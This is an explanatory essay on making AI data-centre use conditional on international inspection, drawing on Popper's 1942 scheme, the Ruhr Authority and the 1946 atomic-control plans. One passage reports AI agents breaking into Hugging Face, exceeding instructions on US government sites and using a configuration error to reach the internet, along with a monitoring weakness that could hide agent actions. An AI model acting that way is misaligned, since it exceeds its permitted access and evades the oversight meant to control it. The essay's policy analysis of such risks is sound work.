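# International Inspection of Dangerous Computing Facilities, with Use Conditional on Verification

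## What does it mean to make the use of computing facilities conditional on inspection?

Under conditional use, a facility may run only while outsiders can verify that its operator is using it properly. Several recent proposals would apply this rule to data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and would have an international inspectorate do the checking. States already admit international inspectors to nuclear facilities and to plants that have made chemical weapons.

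Suppose that inspectors on a routine visit to a data centre find broken seals on a rack of AI chips. Such seals reveal tampering but don't lock the rack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has used metal seals on nuclear material for decades, calls them tamper-indicating devices. The wire is only sturdy enough to survive accidental bumps, as the broadcaster WUSF (2005) explained, but the metal disks that hold its ends are very hard to counterfeit. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, an article about the agency's seals, describes them as a binary sign, either intact or not. The inspectors therefore know that somebody opened the rack, but not why. A technician may have replaced a failed part, or someone may have swapped slow network cables for fast ones so that chips declared for answering users' questions could build a new model.

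Under ordinary inspection, a site keeps running while inspectors investigate. They ask for maintenance records, interview staff and write a report, and any penalty depends on what they can prove. Under conditional use, the rack or the whole site stops as soon as inspectors can no longer vouch for the machines, even if nobody has found the operator guilty of anything. It stays off until the operator has let the inspectors establish what happened.

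Conditional use requires that somebody other than the operator control something the operator needs, such as a digital permission without which the chips do not run, or the supply of replacement chips. The permission must lapse on suspicion, without proof, and the operator must invite an investigation to restore it. This reverses the incentive to delay. An operator with something to hide benefits when an ordinary inquiry drags on, but under conditional use it cannot run its machines during the delay. Honest operators are also affected, since every false alarm leaves expensive hardware idle.

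American meat plants already operate under a simple version of this rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that US producers cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. If the inspectors are absent, slaughter has to stop, whatever the condition of the meat.

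### What the inspectors would be checking

An AI chip is a processor used mainly for training and running AI models. "Compute" is the capacity to carry out calculations, which here means the capacity of large groups of these chips. Training creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its many internal numbers until it performs well on a body of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. A workload is whatever a group of chips is computing at a given moment.

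One arithmetic operation on a number counts as one FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a training run. That total follows from quantities an inspector can hope to know:

size of run = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds

Scher and colleagues calculate how long sixteen H100s would take to perform large computations. The H100, made by the American firm Nvidia, is a common yardstick for chips, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, which is slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. At the same speed per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. If the site kept running while inspectors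 took a week to explain the broken seals, it could complete about sixty runs of that size. This is the best practical argument for halting use before investigating, but it weakens as the amount of suspect equipment shrinks. If the doubt really is confined to a few chips, waiting a week to halt them matters little.

Verification means establishing whether a party follows a rule, using any combination of inspection, measurement and records. Inspection is the part of verification that requires access to a site, which includes checking seals but not taking satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* proposes cameras inside data centres and jointly monitored entrances to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips. Suspension is a temporary stop to some or all use of a facility before anyone has proved a violation. All of this assumes a declared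 facility, meaning that the host state (the state where it is located) has reported it to the inspectorate.

The largest working model of ordinary inspection is the IAEA's safeguards system, which accounts for, monitors and inspects nuclear material. According to an IAEA booklet, the system covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and in 2021 its inspectors, about 275 of whom travel regularly, verified some 27,900 seals. According to the agency's safeguards glossary, the system is meant to verify that states keep their commitments and to deter violations through the risk of early detection, but absolute assurance is impossible, so the IAEA seeks to provide "credible assurances" instead. This limit matters more when use is conditional on inspection. Some doubt always remains, so a rule that stopped a facility on any doubt would never let it run. The rule needs to state the level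 of assurance below which use stops.

### Ownership, administration and inspection

International control can vary widely in strength. In its strongest form, an international body owns the site and the chips and decides who may use them. The closest idea now under discussion is the neutral data centre, which rival states would build and guard jointly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists it as an option for especially sensitive computation.

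Under international administration, a company or a state still owns the machines, but the international body decides what they may do from day to day. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would partly work this way. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors on site had approved it in writing, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if monitoring found worrying capabilities.

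Inspection of nationally owned sites is the lightest form of international control. The owner chooses its own workloads within the rules, and the inspectorate checks that it follows them. Most of the draft takes this approach, under which large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, with continuous monitoring.

How a suspension happens depends on how much control the international body has. A body that owns the site turns the machines off, and one that administers it withholds the next approval. A body that only inspects can report what it finds, but it then relies on the operator or the host state to act, unless the agreement also gives it a way to stop the chips. Conditional use is meant to give inspectors that power while leaving the facility with its owner. States give up less than they would under international ownership, so the inspectorate has less control over the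 machines.

### How a condition differs from a ban

Making use conditional on inspection means permitting an activity and withdrawing permission when verification fails, so how long the machines stand idle depends on the operator's conduct. An unconditional halt forbids the activity no matter how open the operator is to inspection. An export ban blocks chips at the border based on who the buyer is, and does little about chips the buyer already has.

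Scher and colleagues combine export restrictions, a prohibition and conditional use in one draft agreement. Its presumption against selling AI chips to states outside the agreement amounts to an export ban. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the technical body may grant exceptions for purposes such as medical technology. Chips may otherwise keep running existing models as long as supervision can verify that they do nothing prohibited. If the technical body judges that current methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must power off the hardware and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off.

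That wording covers more than the case of the broken seals, because it requires no suspicious event. An operator that had done nothing wrong could lose the use of its chips because good enough monitoring had not yet been invented, and it could not regain that use by being more open. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that chips may have to stay off until the technology matures. They also see the condition as a reason for states to join, since members can keep using their chips and outsiders cannot buy more.

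In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a halt that developers could not shorten by admitting inspectors. Production of chips capable of training frontier models would stop for perhaps ten years, and manufacturers would make only chips suited to inference in the meantime. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the group, describes the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* as a temporary but durable stop. Much of the restraint would be in the hardware, so it would not depend on someone judging each workload correctly. The drawback is that trustworthy developers would have to wait as long as untrustworthy ones.

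### Why compute is the thing to control

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is much the easiest of these to govern, for reasons that have become standard. Large sites are detectable because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, big for its time, drew more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and a supplier can withhold, while a published algorithm can be copied at almost no cost. Few firms make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. In the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, Haydn Belfield, a lead contributor to the 2024 report, compares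 compute to uranium, since nuclear regulation also focuses on an input that is slow, difficult and expensive to produce.

Conditional use depends above all on someone being able to withhold chips. Otherwise, an inspectorate could find and measure a site but have no control over it. Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it. Once the chips are in a data centre, that possessor is the operator, backed by the host state. The inspectorate therefore has to obtain the power to withhold chips through a treaty, a lock in the hardware, or control over future supplies.

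Detection also has limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably not hard to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* warns that some search methods would struggle to find underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites, or to get the same result from fewer operations. Even when inspectors find a building, they still don't know what its chips are computing. Controls on compute also constrain training more than later use, since a single copy of a finished model can run on perhaps a few dozen chips, and anyone who steals the model can make more copies.

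### The dangers, and the pauses of 2026

Scher and colleagues worry most about superintelligence, by which they mean an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers are not on course to learn how to control such a system before building one. This forecast is contested, but the worry is not a fringe one. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Scher and colleagues also list dangers that do not require an AI with aims of its own. Criminals or states could use AI for large cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, a government could use it for surveillance and repression, and a sudden military advantage could tempt one power to strike before another caught up. Inspecting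 computing facilities would help with some of these dangers more than others, because it could reveal a large training run much more readily than one user's misuse of a model already in service.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI then halted development of its models for a time, and did so again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced the second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, they took already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to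 hack a Department of Education site, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. As conditional use would require, OpenAI suspended training before anyone had established how far the problem went. But there was no outside control, and the company itself decided when it was ready to resume. Three weeks later, the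 evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic, a rival developer, also voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation that would let a government block models it deems unsafe and would place independent evaluators inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".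 No international body could have cleared a suspended company to resume. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Program, wrote in July that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

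## What did Karl Popper propose in 1942, and is his argument sound?

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) proposed that the use of harbours, coal and steel should stop on suspicion, and that the suspect must then invite the investigation. This rule is older than any proposal for data centres. Popper wrote the passage in 1942, before the outcome of the Second World War was known. It takes up just over a page in an endnote to volume 1 (chapter 9, note 7, part 2).

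Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in Christchurch, New Zealand, as a Jewish exile from Vienna (Kierstead 2019, *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, and its Enemies*). The book defends the "open society", in which anyone may criticise those in power, against Plato, Hegel and Marx. Popper called it and a companion work his "war effort" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). In the note, he considers what the victors should do with a country that has started a war. He does not name the country, though a reader in 1945 would have thought of Germany.

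### The scheme

Popper begins by predicting that the victors would disagree about how to treat the defeated aggressor. One faction would demand harshness and the other leniency, but both would assume that whatever happened to the state must also happen to its citizens. The harsh faction would prevail at first, and ordinary people would suffer more than they deserved. Yet much of the state's military, political and economic apparatus would survive, because the victors would be reluctant to hurt the innocent. Sympathy in the victorious countries would soon lead them to reverse the policy. The aggressor would then have the means for another war and a grievance that outsiders thought just, while its opponents would doubt their own conduct.

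His remedy is to break the power of the state while leaving its citizens' interests intact. He constructs an example to prove that this is possible.

Popper proposed that the victors cut off the fringe of the country, including its coast and the main sources, though "not all", of its water power, coal and steel. An international authority would permanently administer this territory, which is "never to be returned". The citizens could still use the harbours and raw materials for legitimate business, at no economic disadvantage, provided they invited international commissions to control how the facilities are used. The rules would forbid any use that may help build up a new capacity for war.

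If there is reason to suspect such a use, it stops at once. The suspected party then has to invite a thorough investigation, make it easy to carry out, and offer "satisfactory guarantees" of proper use. Courts of appeal protect the population against controllers who might exploit or humiliate it.

The mines and harbours would thus be under international administration, while the factories they supply would remain national and open to inspection. Popper expected the commissions to meet little resistance, because only co-operation would guarantee the supplies that industry needed. He thought this co-operation would probably come without further interference in the country's internal politics, so the victors would not have to choose its government or reform its schools.

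Redrawing a border in this way seemed less drastic to Popper than it would to a nationalist, because he thought states have no natural boundaries. Earlier in the note, he argues that every frontier depends on the situation at some arbitrarily chosen date, and that peoples have mixed too often for nations to be natural units. He also argues that an international organisation must in the end protect individual people, so moving a frontier is not wrong in itself if nobody is worse off. But he does not say who would govern the people in the severed territory or whether they would keep their citizenship, which is a large omission for a strip that includes a whole coast and the main coalfields.

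### Why a new war would have to begin with a seizure

Popper's scheme puts the former aggressor's main sources of coal and steel under international control, so that country cannot build a large army without first seizing the territory that supplies them. It would therefore have to attack while still weak, whereas a state usually arms first and attacks once it is strong. Popper concludes that such an attack would be hopeless, provided the other countries have kept and developed their own capacity for war.

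Wartime readers would have found the link between heavy industry and armies familiar. TIME's *Strategic Map* measured the combatants' striking power by their productive capacity, and traced Europe's main coalfield along an arc from the Scottish Lowland to Upper Silesia. It also showed how much conquest had raised Germany's capacity. Under Popper's scheme, a state that hoped to make up its losses by conquering its neighbours would have to attack them with whatever force it could build from what it had left.

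The seizure also makes the breach easier to recognise. Governments can argue for years about whether a tractor factory is really a tank factory, but they have much less to argue about when troops are in an international harbour. The other powers also learn of the danger before the new army exists.

Popper does not mention speed, but his argument needs it. Once the aggressor holds the mines, it can begin to rearm, so the attack is hopeless only if

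time for the other powers to decide and act < time to turn the seized coal and steel into an effective army

With tanks, ships and artillery, the other powers would probably have months. Whether they would use them is a political matter.

Popper did not promise an end to war. In the first part of the note, he compares an international organisation that has lawmakers, administrators, courts and an armed force with the same institutions inside a state. Those institutions are worth having even though they sometimes fail, because they have made crime comparatively unimportant without abolishing it. He expected no more of their international counterparts. He even thought it harmful to promise the end of all wars, because people who believe the promise may have no force ready when war breaks out. He kept this view for the rest of his life. In *We Are in Danger of a Third World War*, an interview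 about the war in Bosnia, Popper (1993) again said that peace between countries needs weapons behind it for the same reasons that the police at home need them.

The comparison weakens as the damage from a single failure grows. A town can live with the burglaries its police fail to prevent, but a system that usually deters war may not be good enough when one war may kill millions. In the same interview, Popper worried about Soviet hydrogen bombs, which he said had at least 3,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

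The last part of the note answers people who think that peace requires finding and removing the causes of war. Popper replies that we wear an overcoat in cold weather without removing the causes of the cold. Removing causes works, he says, only when we know a short list of conditions, at least one of which must be present for the event to happen, and can control all of them. He doubts that anyone could draw up such a list for war in general. But his own scheme does something similar on a smaller scale, by giving outsiders control of one thing that a particular country needs for a particular kind of war. The scheme doesn't have to change the country's motives, apart from the hope of "getting away with it", which he counts among the important causes of war.

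A brief search turned up no scholarly discussion of the coal-and-steel scheme. The controversy over the book has centred on its attack on Plato, as Kierstead's article recounts, and continues today. De Sterke (2026), in *Si vis pacem, para bellum*, argues that Plato was no militarist and tried to end violence by balancing opposed interests. Hacohen (2018), in *Karl Popper, the open society, and the cosmopolitan democratic empire*, examines a related idea, the tolerant multinational empire that Popper favoured over the nation-state. Gerson (2019), in *Nationality in the open society*, does cite the note, but for its international institutions. He observes that Popper wanted an international legislature, executive and judiciary without a corresponding world electorate.

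### Inputs and suspicion

Popper claims to have shown only that it is "not impossible" to treat a state harshly and its citizens leniently, and one workable example is enough to show that. But he also predicts that the state would have no choice but to co-operate. This holds only if the state can neither do without the controlled inputs nor replace them, and if its misuse of them would arouse suspicion. Other powers must also have superior force and the will to use it, and the controllers must be fair. Popper also assumes that the state has already lost a war, so nobody needs its consent.

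Popper gives no figure for how much coal and steel the state could keep. The state might work its remaining mines harder or stockpile part of what it receives for civilian use. The commissions could limit stockpiling by comparing deliveries with what civilian industry plausibly consumes, though they would need careful accounts. Popper mentions a "fringe" of international territory only along the coast, so a friendly neighbour might still supply the state overland. Imports would be less of a problem if the fringe also ran along the land borders, since foreign steel would then have to cross international territory.

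Substitutes are harder to judge in advance. Germany was already making motor fuel from coal, which was itself a controlled input, but a future substitute might not depend on one. The premise is strongest for the kind of war Popper knew, which consumed huge amounts of steel and fuel. It was already weakening when his book came out, in the same year as the first atomic bombs. A state with a few such bombs needs far less steel to do the same damage, and controls on bulk steel would probably not reveal that it was making them.

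Steel for a tank starts out much like steel for a tractor, so inspectors would have to judge its purpose from what happens to it later. The international authority would know how much metal left the mines and harbours, but the commissions would have to follow it into the factories. Popper seems to intend this, since he expects the state to invite "international control of its industry". An operator can hide a few tonnes of steel, but a conventional army is harder to hide because an armoured division needs large factories, depots and training grounds.

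Popper's rule against any use that "may help" a new war effort is too broad to apply literally. Railways carry troops, and a lorry factory can equip an army. If the commissions forbade all such uses, they would break his promise that citizens would suffer no economic disadvantage. They would therefore have to decide how much military value was too much, and Popper does not explain how. He also does not say what counts as a reason for suspicion, who declares it, or how long an investigation may last.

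Popper's "satisfactory guarantees" must mean something less than certainty, like the IAEA's "credible assurances". This fits his philosophy that, as Gerson puts it, further evidence can overturn any conclusion. Finding one hidden shell factory would prove that the state had misused its steel, but no number of clean inspections could prove that no such factory existed.

### Force and the will to use it

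Popper states openly that the other countries must keep their superior force. His argument also assumes that they will be willing to use it. That assumption is the weakest point in the argument, and Popper himself provides the best evidence against it.

The League of Nations, the organisation of states founded after the First World War, did not act when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. The seizure was visible, but nobody responded with force. Popper blames this largely on a general feeling that the League existed to end wars and not to wage them. In the 1993 interview, he also criticises the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, who saw concessions to Hitler as his main duty and, in Popper's view, helped Hitler for a long time. Popper also complains that the United Nations could intervene only when both the West and Russia agreed, and that Western governments were not using their huge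 air superiority to stop the killing in Bosnia.

In 1942, Popper proposed setting expectations in advance. He argued that a body that expects to fight now and then will keep a force ready, and that a fair policy towards the defeated population will spare its members the guilt that had made earlier victors hesitate. He claimed that the slide into a new aggression can be avoided "if, and only if" the victors distinguish the state from its citizens from the start. That claim is too strong, because guilt is only one reason governments fail to act. They may also be tired of war, divided among themselves, or unwilling to risk soldiers for a distant coalfield.

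Because the territory is never to be returned, the will to defend it has to last indefinitely. Popper doubted in 1993 that memories of war could last even fifty years. He said that no politician then in power had been fully mature by the time of the Second World War, and that too much time had passed for people to grasp what had happened. A patient state could pass every inspection for two generations and wait for the other powers to lose interest or quarrel. Popper predicts that the state would have to "change its attitude radically", but his argument shows only that it would have to behave well while the territory was guarded.

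### Fair controllers and a defeated target

The controllers would come from countries with their own interests. A rival steelmaker gains when the suspect's furnaces are idle, and because suspicion alone is enough to stop them, it gains even if the investigation finds nothing. Unfair treatment would also revive the cycle that Popper wanted to break, by giving the state the grievance of "one who has been wronged".

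His courts of appeal address this danger, but he does not say who would appoint the judges or whether they could restore coal supplies while a case was pending. This omission is surprising because, according to Gerson, officeholders in Popper's open society face sanction from the people they govern, and even elected assemblies need restraints. The commissions would answer to the member states, but the people whose work they could stop might have no vote in any of those states, which would leave the courts as their only protection.

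A suspension also makes it harder to keep the promise to treat citizens leniently. According to Shearmur (2008), Popper believed at this time in an ethical individualism in which the well-being of individuals and their protection from injustice and exploitation were what counted. But when the coal stops, miners lose their wages and families may lose their heating, whether or not they knew of any plan to rearm. Popper thought that damage to national pride was the only harm to citizens that the victors could not avoid. This is plausible while supplies flow, but during a suspension it is true only if the controllers can stop the suspect factory and leave the rest of the country running.

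Popper is also unclear about who has to invite the inspectors. He first makes access depend on an invitation from the citizens, but a few lines later he requires the state to co-operate. The difference matters when a government refuses inspections that its people would have accepted. A dictator might accept a ruined civilian economy to keep a weapons plant secret, and the people would bear most of the hardship. The incentive Popper proposes is strongest where the rulers depend on the people who would lose their supplies.

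Popper's scheme assumes a defeated country. The victors can draw the new frontier without asking, and the defeated state has no army to stop them. Popper says this state would invite inspection but would also be forced to, so the invitation is not consent in the ordinary sense. He does not ask the victors to accept the same terms. If every state gave up its coal and steel, none would have the superior force the scheme requires, and the international organisation would need its own army and war industry.

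An undefeated state can refuse to give up its coast and mines. Outsiders would then have to conquer it or offer it something it wanted in return for inspection, such as materials it could not produce. Popper does not discuss such a bargain. His proposal was meant for the position the Allies reached in May 1945, when Germany had surrendered and they could decide what to do with the Ruhr, its main centre of coal and steel.

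## What came of the post-war plans to put German industry and atomic plants under international control?

In April 1949, almost four years after the war in Europe ended, six Western governments agreed on an international authority to divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between Germany and its customers abroad. The authority lasted about three years, until France and West Germany put their coal and steel under common rules. In 1946, the United States had proposed much stronger control of atomic energy, including international ownership of mines and plants, but it never reached agreement with the Soviet Union.

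### From trusteeship to regulation

Like Popper, the Dutch ambassador in Washington, Alexander Loudon, looked to heavy industry. In March 1943, he proposed that Allied trustees take over most of the shares in every German industry, old or new. According to the Auckland Star's *Post-War Germany* (1943), the businessmen among the trustees could have no connection with a similar industry at home, which would have kept a foreign steelmaker from running its German rival. But Loudon also suggested allotting seats according to each country's claims against the Axis. This would have given the most say to the countries that were owed the most, although he wanted the trustees to put preventing rearmament ahead of repayment.

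In 1944, Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary, suggested an international zone that would include the Ruhr. He also wanted to strip the area of its industry, which would have left the zone's controllers little to inspect. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, the Soviet Delegation (1945) proposed keeping the Ruhr inside Germany but having a council of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and France administer it, with its industry used for reparations. The conference's final protocol did not include this proposal, which would have given the Soviet Union a share in running the main industrial district of the British zone.

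France wanted international ownership of the Ruhr's mines and steelworks. Britain and the United States instead put the mines under German management in November 1947, according to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, a history from an archive on European integration. The Americans accepted a regulatory body the next spring, on condition that it served the Marshall Plan, their aid programme for European recovery. By then they wanted the Ruhr to produce more, because the rest of Western Europe needed its coal.

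### What the Ruhr Authority could do

Under the *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), the Authority's council had fifteen votes. France, Germany, Britain and the United States had three each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Most decisions needed eight votes. The occupying powers were to cast Germany's votes until they judged that a German government had taken on its duties, and in practice a British officer represented Germany. With Germany's three votes, Britain and the United States could therefore outvote everyone else if they agreed.

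The council set minimum amounts of coal, coke (a fuel that steelworks make from coal) and steel for export, after considering Germany's essential needs. It could also require changes to prices, freight rates or tariffs that discriminated against foreign buyers. To check compliance, its officials could demand reports, question witnesses and examine records and installations in the Ruhr, and elsewhere in Germany under a special procedure. They could also ask how much Germany was getting from other sources.

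The Military Security Board, which the three Western occupying powers set up in January 1949, carried out most of the disarmament. The Board inspected and advised, and the military governors gave the orders. The occupation authorities also kept the power to control supplies of Ruhr coal, coke and steel to any industry that the Allies had banned or limited for security reasons. This arrangement came closest to meeting Popper's condition, because the inspectors reported to officials who could cut off a suspect factory's coal.

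When the occupation ended, that power was to pass to a body named in a peace settlement or, failing that, to the six governments' representatives on the Authority. The six also put off deciding whether the Board, the Authority or a new body would later supervise the industries' ownership and investment plans and keep people who had furthered Nazi aggression out of management.

Under the agreement, if the six governments' representatives thought that the German government was doing or allowing something that might frustrate the Authority's work, they could order Germany to stop it at once, pending an investigation. Germany then had fifteen days to ask for a hearing. If it lost the hearing, failed to attend or did not ask for one in time, and still did not comply, the representatives could declare it in default. A simple majority of the six governments' twelve votes was enough, and Germany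 had no vote on the question.

After declaring a default, the representatives could only recommend measures. During the occupation, their recommendations went to the occupation authorities, who had troops in the country. Afterwards they would go to the six governments, which were to act under a peace settlement that did not yet exist. The Authority could order a suspension on suspicion, but the suspension was only an order to the German government to stop what it was doing or allowing. It did not by itself cut off anyone's coal, so the Authority needed others to enforce it.

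Keller (1950), in *Ruhr Industrialists Riding Back to Power on Allied Policies*, claimed that the International Authority for the Ruhr had never functioned at all, because British and American control groups still ran coal and steel production. However, Keller was attacking Allied policy in a socialist newspaper, and CVCE says the Authority began operating in September 1949. CVCE does describe the Authority's powers and finances as very limited, and says its role overlapped with that of the Allied High Commission, which supervised the new West German government. Germany complied mainly because it was occupied.

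### Why France and Germany replaced it

Most Germans disliked the Authority, which many saw as the occupation under another name. Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first chancellor in 1949, wanted to extend it to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg industrial basins, so that the countries supervising German industry would accept supervision of their own. He did not ask for an end to all control.

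The Authority's members were losing interest in it as well. Britain preferred to take important questions to the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation, where every decision needed its consent. France resented British and American dominance of the council. The shortages that had made export quotas valuable were also easing. Yet the French government would not simply release the Ruhr, so its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, promised Adenauer that the Authority would be abolished once a common market in coal and steel existed. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating that market, the European Coal and Steel Community, in April 1951. The Authority stopped operating the following year.

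The Community addressed the fairness of the controllers, a problem Popper had left to courts of appeal. It put French steelworks under the same rules as German ones and gave Germany a part in making those rules. The Community is much weaker evidence that control of coal and steel prevents rearmament, because West Germany had little reason to arm in secret. It had foreign troops on its soil and relied on them for protection against the Soviet Union. It began to rearm openly in 1955, with the approval of the Western powers that had disarmed it. Popper meant his controls to be permanent, but the Western victors' wish to keep Germany disarmed lasted ten years and ended because they had come to see the Soviet Union as more dangerous.

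### Why inspecting national atomic plants was not enough

In January 1946, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the best known of them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which the consultants wrote, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

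The consultants first tried to make inspection work through the obvious plan, in which states would renounce atomic bombs, run their own atomic industries, and admit inspectors to look for cheating. They concluded unanimously that this plan could not provide security, though they thought inspection was vital as one part of a larger system.

International control of atomic plants was difficult because the peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of the same steps. A state could mine uranium, refine it and produce material for fission (the splitting of atoms to release energy) without breaking a promise not to build bombs, yet complete much of the work needed for one. Inspectors would have to watch every stage and judge the purpose of work that was itself lawful.

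Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. That is more than now travel regularly for the whole IAEA, though the agency uses seals and cameras for part of its work. Besides checking instruments, the inspectors would question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and perhaps even students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

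They also doubted that good scientists would become inspectors. Inspectors need to know as much as the people they inspect, because they can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they don't know. But a body that only policed other people's work would offer talented researchers a dreary career, so its knowledge would fall behind.

Even with more and better inspectors, states would still fear one another. If each state owned plants that it could convert to bomb-making, each would suspect the others of preparing to do so, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants therefore wanted to remove the dangerous plants from national control entirely.

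### What the international authority would own

International control of atomic plants seemed practical because uranium was indispensable for producing atomic explosives or power on a large scale. Whoever controlled the world's uranium would therefore control the whole field. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, could be used for this only in combination with uranium.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of both metals. It would run the mines and refineries, the plants that enriched uranium, and the reactors that made plutonium, the other bomb material. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, partly so it would be the first to learn of new dangers.

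States and companies could do the rest under licence, which meant running small research reactors, making radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually building power stations. The Authority would keep owning the fuel and lease it to them, and the lease would give the Authority's staff the right to enter their buildings. This is a form of conditional use, in which the controller has power over the operator because it owns something the operator has to replenish.

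The consultants thought leased fuel would be safe because the Authority would first "denature" it, or make it unsuitable for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this is not technically possible, although people believed it was at the time. Power stations, which would have been the largest class of supposedly safe activity, would therefore have needed much closer inspection than the consultants planned.

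Ownership would have made it much easier to look for cheating. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended, and inspectors would not have to find out where the ore went, as they would if states could lawfully mine it. A secret programme would need many such illegal operations, from mining the ore to building the bomb, and the consultants thought an effort of that size would be impossible to hide.

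They were less sure how the Authority could get into a suspected site that it had no right to enter. They suggested that it present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state to admit inspectors. They did not explain what would happen if the state refused, and admitted that the idea raised "a host of questions".

### How a seizure would serve as a warning

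The Authority could not defend its plants against the country where they stood, and the consultants thought any United Nations guard would be little more than token. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no state would gain much by seizing those on its own territory. As in Popper's scheme, a seizure would be an open sign of warlike intent, and other states could respond by taking over the plants in their own countries.

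Popper wanted the other powers to remain stronger than the former aggressor, whereas the consultants wanted a balance. Under their plan, a state that seized its plants would have a head start but no lasting advantage. If all the plants were equally good,

head start = time the other states take to notice the seizure and decide to respond

A two-week delay would matter little if a first bomb took a year to make, but a great deal if the plant already held enough material for several bombs. The consultants therefore wanted the Authority to keep its stocks small and in a form unsuitable for weapons. Since denaturing would not have worked as they expected, the warning would have been shorter than they thought.

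Their answer to a breakdown of the plan was thus a race that every major power would start from a similar position. This is better than a surprise attack, but it does little for a country without its own plants, which would have to rely on a friendly power to join the race. The plan would also have put bomb-making equipment in countries that had none.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the idea of an international authority but changed its terms. He wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto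 to protect them. He also left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

The consultants had relied much less on threats. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their approach as openness and cooperative security, which depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch's motives for his changes included a wish to limit the risk to the United States if the plan failed, and vanity. He had refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report.

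Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban atomic weapons first. States would destroy all their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would continue to apply. Only the United States had any bombs, and it would have given them up before it could know whether anyone else was making them.

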